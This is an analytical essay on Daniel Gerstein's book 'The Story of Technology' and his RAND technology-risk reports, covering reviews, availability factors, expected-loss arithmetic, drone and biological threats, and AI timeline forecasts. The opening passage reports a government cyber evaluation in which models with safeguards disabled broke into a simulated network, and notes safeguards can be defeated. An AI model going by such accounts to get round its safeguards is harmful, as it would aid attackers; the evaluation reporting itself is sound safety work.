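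Almost anyone in a rich country could afford $50, but the test conditions favored the models. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The AI Security Institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the abstract of its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. For now, the capability is mainly available to the company that holds the model and to anyone it trusts with an unrestricted version. An individual could get it by defeating the safeguards, stealing the model, or downloading an equally capable one if a developer released it. In the last two cases, controlling the technology would mean controlling a file.

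Gerstein's description fits biology less well. The Belfer Center warns that language models can already help inexperienced people search the literature and troubleshoot laboratory work. The need for laboratories, trained staff and specialized equipment is still a barrier to misuse, although the center thinks it is weakening. Gerstein's claim is easier to defend for organized groups than for individuals. Langan Riekhof and Lin give the example of the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, whose drone attacks disrupted Red Sea shipping and forced allied navies to respond.

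Gerstein's third claim is that technology development has few controls and that they normally come after harm becomes apparent. Two American state laws on AI, both described in *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), are partial exceptions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers of advanced AI with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

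Legislators passed both laws before any AI system had caused a large-scale disaster. Their timing counts against Gerstein's claim but doesn't refute it, because he wrote "normally" and the controls are light. Companies must publish a safety framework but largely decide what it contains, and they report incidents only after something has gone wrong. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. The Belfer Center finds no comprehensive federal system for reviewing models before release or stopping their deployment.

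DNA synthesis is a better example of Gerstein's complaint. The danger is well known and the center has a specific remedy, but US rules on screening orders apply to federally funded research and do not bind every private supplier.

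## Reviews of the book and Gerstein's later assessments at RAND

Most reviews of *The Story of Technology* are favorable, though some of the warmest praise comes from people who knew Gerstein. Gerstein's later assessments at RAND partly correct a weakness that one reviewer found in the book.

### The reviews and endorsements

Publishers Weekly called the book "invitingly accessible" and a useful starting point for anyone concerned about humanity's future. The reviewer's one complaint was occasional jargon, such as "priorities and funding for S&T, R&D, and I&M". The complaint seems fair. Barnett noted that the list of acronyms runs to more than four pages, although he offered this as a sign of how hard the subject is. Anyone who sells equipment to the Pentagon has to learn some of those acronyms, but Gerstein could easily have spelled out the ones the reviewer quoted.

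The same reviewer admired the closing section for its broad, simply phrased questions, such as whether anyone can stop changes to what it means to be human. Such questions are easy to read partly because someone else has to do the hard work of answering them.

The most substantial criticism comes from ElFarmawi, who teaches information technology and business at a community college. Her 2022 review praises the book's detail and recommends it to engineers, teachers and students. But she considers the book limited by its close focus on Gerstein's time at the DHS directorate, because his experience doesn't generalize to areas of society that have changed very slowly. She also finds little in it about business, health, industry and academia, and wants future books to cover more countries and topics.

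ElFarmawi's criticism about industry is a little harsh if Gerstein's slides are a fair guide to the book. In them, Gerstein names industry as the largest funder of research and discusses how government should work with it. But he treats companies mainly as suppliers that the government needs or as a complication for its controls, and hardly ever as businesses with their own customers. ElFarmawi is right about the viewpoint. A research agency mostly sees technologies that somebody is trying to introduce, so its experience is a poor guide to why, for example, many hospitals kept their fax machines for decades after email arrived.

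Barnett's review is by far the most enthusiastic. He called the book the best he had read on the subject, compared it to Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time* and recommended it for leadership courses. He also disclosed that he knew Gerstein from the Pentagon and got an advance copy from him. His description of the contents is still useful, but his ranking is weak evidence, because he read the book in a morning and the real test of a framework for assessing technology is whether its assessments turn out to be right.

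The endorsements on Simon & Schuster's page for the book are advertising, and they are better evidence of its intended readers than of its quality. Four of the six endorsers had held senior posts in the military or DHS: the generals David Petraeus and Wesley Clark; Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security; and Tara O'Toole. O'Toole, who called Gerstein's recommendations "eminently reasonable", knew the subject well but was not a disinterested judge. She headed the DHS directorate when he joined it as deputy, which HSToday dates to August 2011. By the time she endorsed the book she was an executive at In-Q-Tel, which Gerstein's slides list among the new ways for government to obtain technology.

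Steve Barrera, a reader on Goodreads, complained that the book covers a lot "but never very deeply". His complaint fits the book's long list of management tools and its undeveloped red lines.

### Five factors for availability

In his 2019 slides, Gerstein warned of an emerging "tech war" with China and Russia. He took up that theme in his next book, *Tech Wars: Transforming U.S. Technology Development* (Praeger, September 2022), which is about how the United States develops technology in that competition.

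His method is easier to follow in a series of reports that he and colleagues at RAND wrote for DHS. The department wanted a way to evaluate emerging technologies and understand what they meant for homeland security. As NISO summarizes the 2024 report on AI, the authors first asked how available the technology would be over the next ten years, using five factors:

- scientific and technological maturity
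- uses, demand and market forces
- resources
- policy, legal, ethical and regulatory barriers
- accessibility

They then assessed risk in terms of threats, vulnerabilities and consequences.

The factors may have grown out of the book, whose appendix also offers a framework for assessing "availability", but NISO credits the method to the RAND team and doesn't mention the book. Technology readiness levels cover only the first factor. The wider list partly answers ElFarmawi's objection, since an analyst rating market forces must consider buyers outside the government. But the client was still DHS, and its missions determined which technologies and dangers the team studied.

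### AI in critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means systems a society can't do without, such as power, water and transport. According to RAND, the 22-page AI report draws on research about smart cities, which use sensors and software to run public services. prog.world's *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* covers each of the five factors at greater length.

In assessing AI's maturity, Gerstein and his co-author Erin Leidy treated it as a collection of interdependent technologies. Progress would depend on computing power, advanced chips, robotics, machine learning, language processing and the ability to gather and protect data. A shortage of any of these could hold back the rest, a practical consequence of what Gerstein calls convergence. They considered AI mature only in particular applications, such as diagnosing patients, detecting fraud and predicting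 when vehicles need maintenance. Models already exceeded people at recognizing speech and images, and reached roughly 85% to 98% of human ability at common sense, basic mathematics and writing code. The mathematics figure is now the most outdated, because a model has since settled the invariant subspace problem.

The authors thought demand for AI looked strong and expected the technology to become as widespread as the internet and mobile phones. Power companies already had a use for it in forecasting their customers' electricity needs. The authors saw the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 as a preview of how AI would reach infrastructure. The public tried it and found problems with its accuracy and consistency, which the developers hurried to correct.

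That sequence is tolerable for a chatbot, whose users can usually ignore a bad answer. A control system that opens the wrong valve at a water plant may do damage before anyone can correct it. The authors recognized that the stakes would be very high. Private companies own much of the infrastructure, so the people who decide how quickly to adopt AI will often profit from its efficiency, while their neighbors share the harm if it fails.

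The main resource in prog.world's account is data, which must be plentiful, varied and accurate. If a power company trains a model only on data from mild winters, the model may badly underestimate demand in a severe one. Law also affects what data developers use. Writers and artists objected that developers had used their work without paying, and according to prog.world, developers might respond by leaving protected material out of their training data.

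The five factors are therefore not independent, and the list works better as a set of questions than for calculating a total score. A copyright dispute, for example, is a legal barrier, but it can also create a shortage of data and so slow technical progress. An analyst who rated each factor separately and added up the scores could count that dispute three times.

AI's benefits and dangers are hardest to separate when it comes to accessibility, because falling prices let both small-town water utilities and extortionists afford it. Gerstein and Leidy expected malicious users to become more numerous and more capable as the technology spread. Those users could use AI to find weaknesses in software, write malware that antivirus programs miss, and trick employees into giving them access.

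The legal factor affects the two groups differently. A privacy law may delay the utility's project by a year but make no difference to a criminal abroad. NISO notes that the report covers both AI that runs infrastructure and AI that adversaries use against it, so a careful analyst would need to assess the five factors separately for each group. A single rating could make a technology look less available to attackers than it is.

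### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

In this scheme, a threat is someone or something that could cause harm, a vulnerability is a weakness that would let the harm happen, and the consequence is the damage. In the simplest mathematical version, an analyst multiplies three numbers:

expected loss = chance of an attack × chance that it succeeds × damage if it does

Suppose a water company has a 10% chance of facing a serious cyberattack in a given year, an attack would succeed 30% of the time, and a success would cost $50 million. The expected loss is 0.10 × 0.30 × $50 million, or $1.5 million a year. If AI doubled both the chance of an attack and the chance of success, the expected loss would rise to $6 million, even though each successful attack did no more damage than before. (These numbers are only an illustration and do not come from RAND.)

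The multiplication is easy, but good inputs are hard to find. Nobody has a long record of AI-assisted attacks on water plants from which to estimate a yearly chance. Attackers also choose their targets and may move on to another company if one improves its defenses. The chance of an attack therefore depends partly on vulnerability, and an analyst can't estimate the two separately.

DHS had trouble with this approach well before the RAND reports. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found "numerous shortcomings" in how DHS applied it. Many of the department's models were weak, some because they were too complex for risk managers to easily use or validate.

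A 22-page report in ordinary language avoids that complexity, but it can leave officials with no numbers to compare. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the audit office of the US Congress, criticized the guidance DHS gave agencies that had to assess AI risks to infrastructure. The guidance did not have them fully measure how much harm an attack could do or how likely one was. Without those estimates, an official can list the dangers but has little basis for deciding which to spend money on first.

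### Drone swarms and synthetic pandemics

RAND applied the same approach to drone swarms, which are groups of drones that coordinate with one another. The main finding, according to the abstract in Counter-IED Report's *Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis*, is that drones and swarms are already a threat and that the threat will grow as the technology matures. RAND divided the next ten years into three periods: up to three years, three to five, and five to ten. This helps buyers, who can meet a near-term threat only with existing equipment but have time to fund research against a distant one. It also lets readers check the early forecasts without waiting a decade.

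In *Responding to President Trump's Recent Executive Orders on Drones*, Gerstein (2025) described what such threats might look like. Smugglers could use swarms of drones to carry contraband across the southern border or to watch the officers looking for them, and a very small drone could follow someone into a sensitive building to eavesdrop. He urged officials to ask how to divide resources, whether the necessary laws exist and whether the country is organized to deal with the threats.

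In their report on synthetic pandemics in *Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis*, Gerstein, Espinosa and Leidy (2024) assess the risk that someone could cause a pandemic with an engineered virus. They expected more potential terrorists to gain access to the relevant knowledge and tools over ten years, and concluded that even skilled attackers could not be sure of causing a pandemic. The Sociable quotes the report's main findings in *Advances in biotech increase potential for synthetic pandemics, bioterror attacks* (2024), but its own commentary is conspiratorial.

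This case shows why it is useful to judge availability and risk separately. Wider access raises the number of people who might attempt an attack, but officials can't infer from it how likely an attempt is to become a pandemic. That uncertainty is not very reassuring, because an attack could kill many people without spreading around the world.

### Will AI still be narrow in 2034?

The boldest forecast in the series is Gerstein and Leidy's judgment that AI would "very likely" still be narrow in 2034, the end of their ten-year period. US intelligence agencies use "very likely" to mean a probability of about 80% to 95%. If Gerstein and Leidy meant the same, they gave general AI at most about a 20% chance of arriving by then.

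Some prominent forecasters now expect it much sooner. Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) that Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published the same month by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is closer to Gerstein's third stage, super AI, than to his second.

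These are still forecasts, and Legg helped found one of the companies trying to build the technology. The AI Futures Project had also changed its estimates sharply in one update, and they could move back again. Before November, even the author with the earliest forecast gave AI only a 50% chance of replacing the best researchers before 2029.

The current abilities of AI models are firmer evidence. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, is hard to call narrow. It is one of the two models that broke into the British government's simulated company network without human help. An engineer, Carter Church, also used it to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours, according to AFP's *'Mixed feelings'* (October 2026).

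Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025) describes a broader test, in which AI agents do real freelance projects and are scored on how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). That is a large gain in about a year, but the model still fell short of the professional on most projects.

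Whether Gerstein and Leidy are right so far depends on how "narrow" and "general" are defined. If "narrow" means limited to particular tasks, their forecast is already wrong. If "general" means having the full range of human abilities, as in Gerstein's three stages, AI has not reached that level as of December 2026, and the forecast could still prove correct. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, uses a similarly demanding definition. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reported that he expects such a system within two to three years. If he is right, the forecast will be proved wrong about five years before its period ends.

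None of the three stages describes current AI, which can attempt almost any task on a computer but does some brilliantly and others badly. An official who read in 2024 that AI would stay narrow might reasonably have planned for tools that help human hackers with one step at a time. The British test measured whether a model can break into a well-defended network by itself, how often it succeeds and what it costs. The manager of a power company would find that far more useful than knowing whether the model counts as general.

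### Making the ratings repeatable

Another weakness is that a rating may depend heavily on who wrote the report, which a different RAND study addresses. *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion on Malicious Biological Agent Development Capabilities* (Del Castello and Willis, 2025) proposes a method for measuring how advances in the life sciences could lower the barriers to biological weapons for groups other than governments. Del Castello and Willis used expert elicitation, in which analysts ask specialists structured questions and combine the answers, to assess the current and near-term maturity of eight technologies.

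Both approaches consider how mature a technology is and how widely it has spread. Gerstein's five factors cover more, including markets and law, and suit an official who wants a short overview of an unfamiliar subject. Del Castello and Willis's narrower approach makes change easier to see. If experts answering the same question rate a technology 3 out of 5 in 2025 and 4 out of 5 in 2027, an official has a reason to review the controls. Two essays by different authors, one calling the technology "emerging" and the other "increasingly available", would be much harder to compare.

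A repeatable assessment can still be inaccurate, because experts who all share a mistaken assumption will repeat the mistake every time. A change in the panel can also be mistaken for a change in the technology, for example if the second group includes more people who build the equipment and fewer who study terrorism. Del Castello and Willis recommend that future work consult a broader variety of experts.

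The forecast about narrow AI would have suited this treatment. If Gerstein and Leidy had asked twenty specialists for the probability of general AI by 2034, and the answers had ranged from 5% to 70%, officials would have learned how much the experts disagreed, which the phrase "very likely" does not show. Gerstein and Leidy would also have had to define general AI in writing before asking the question.
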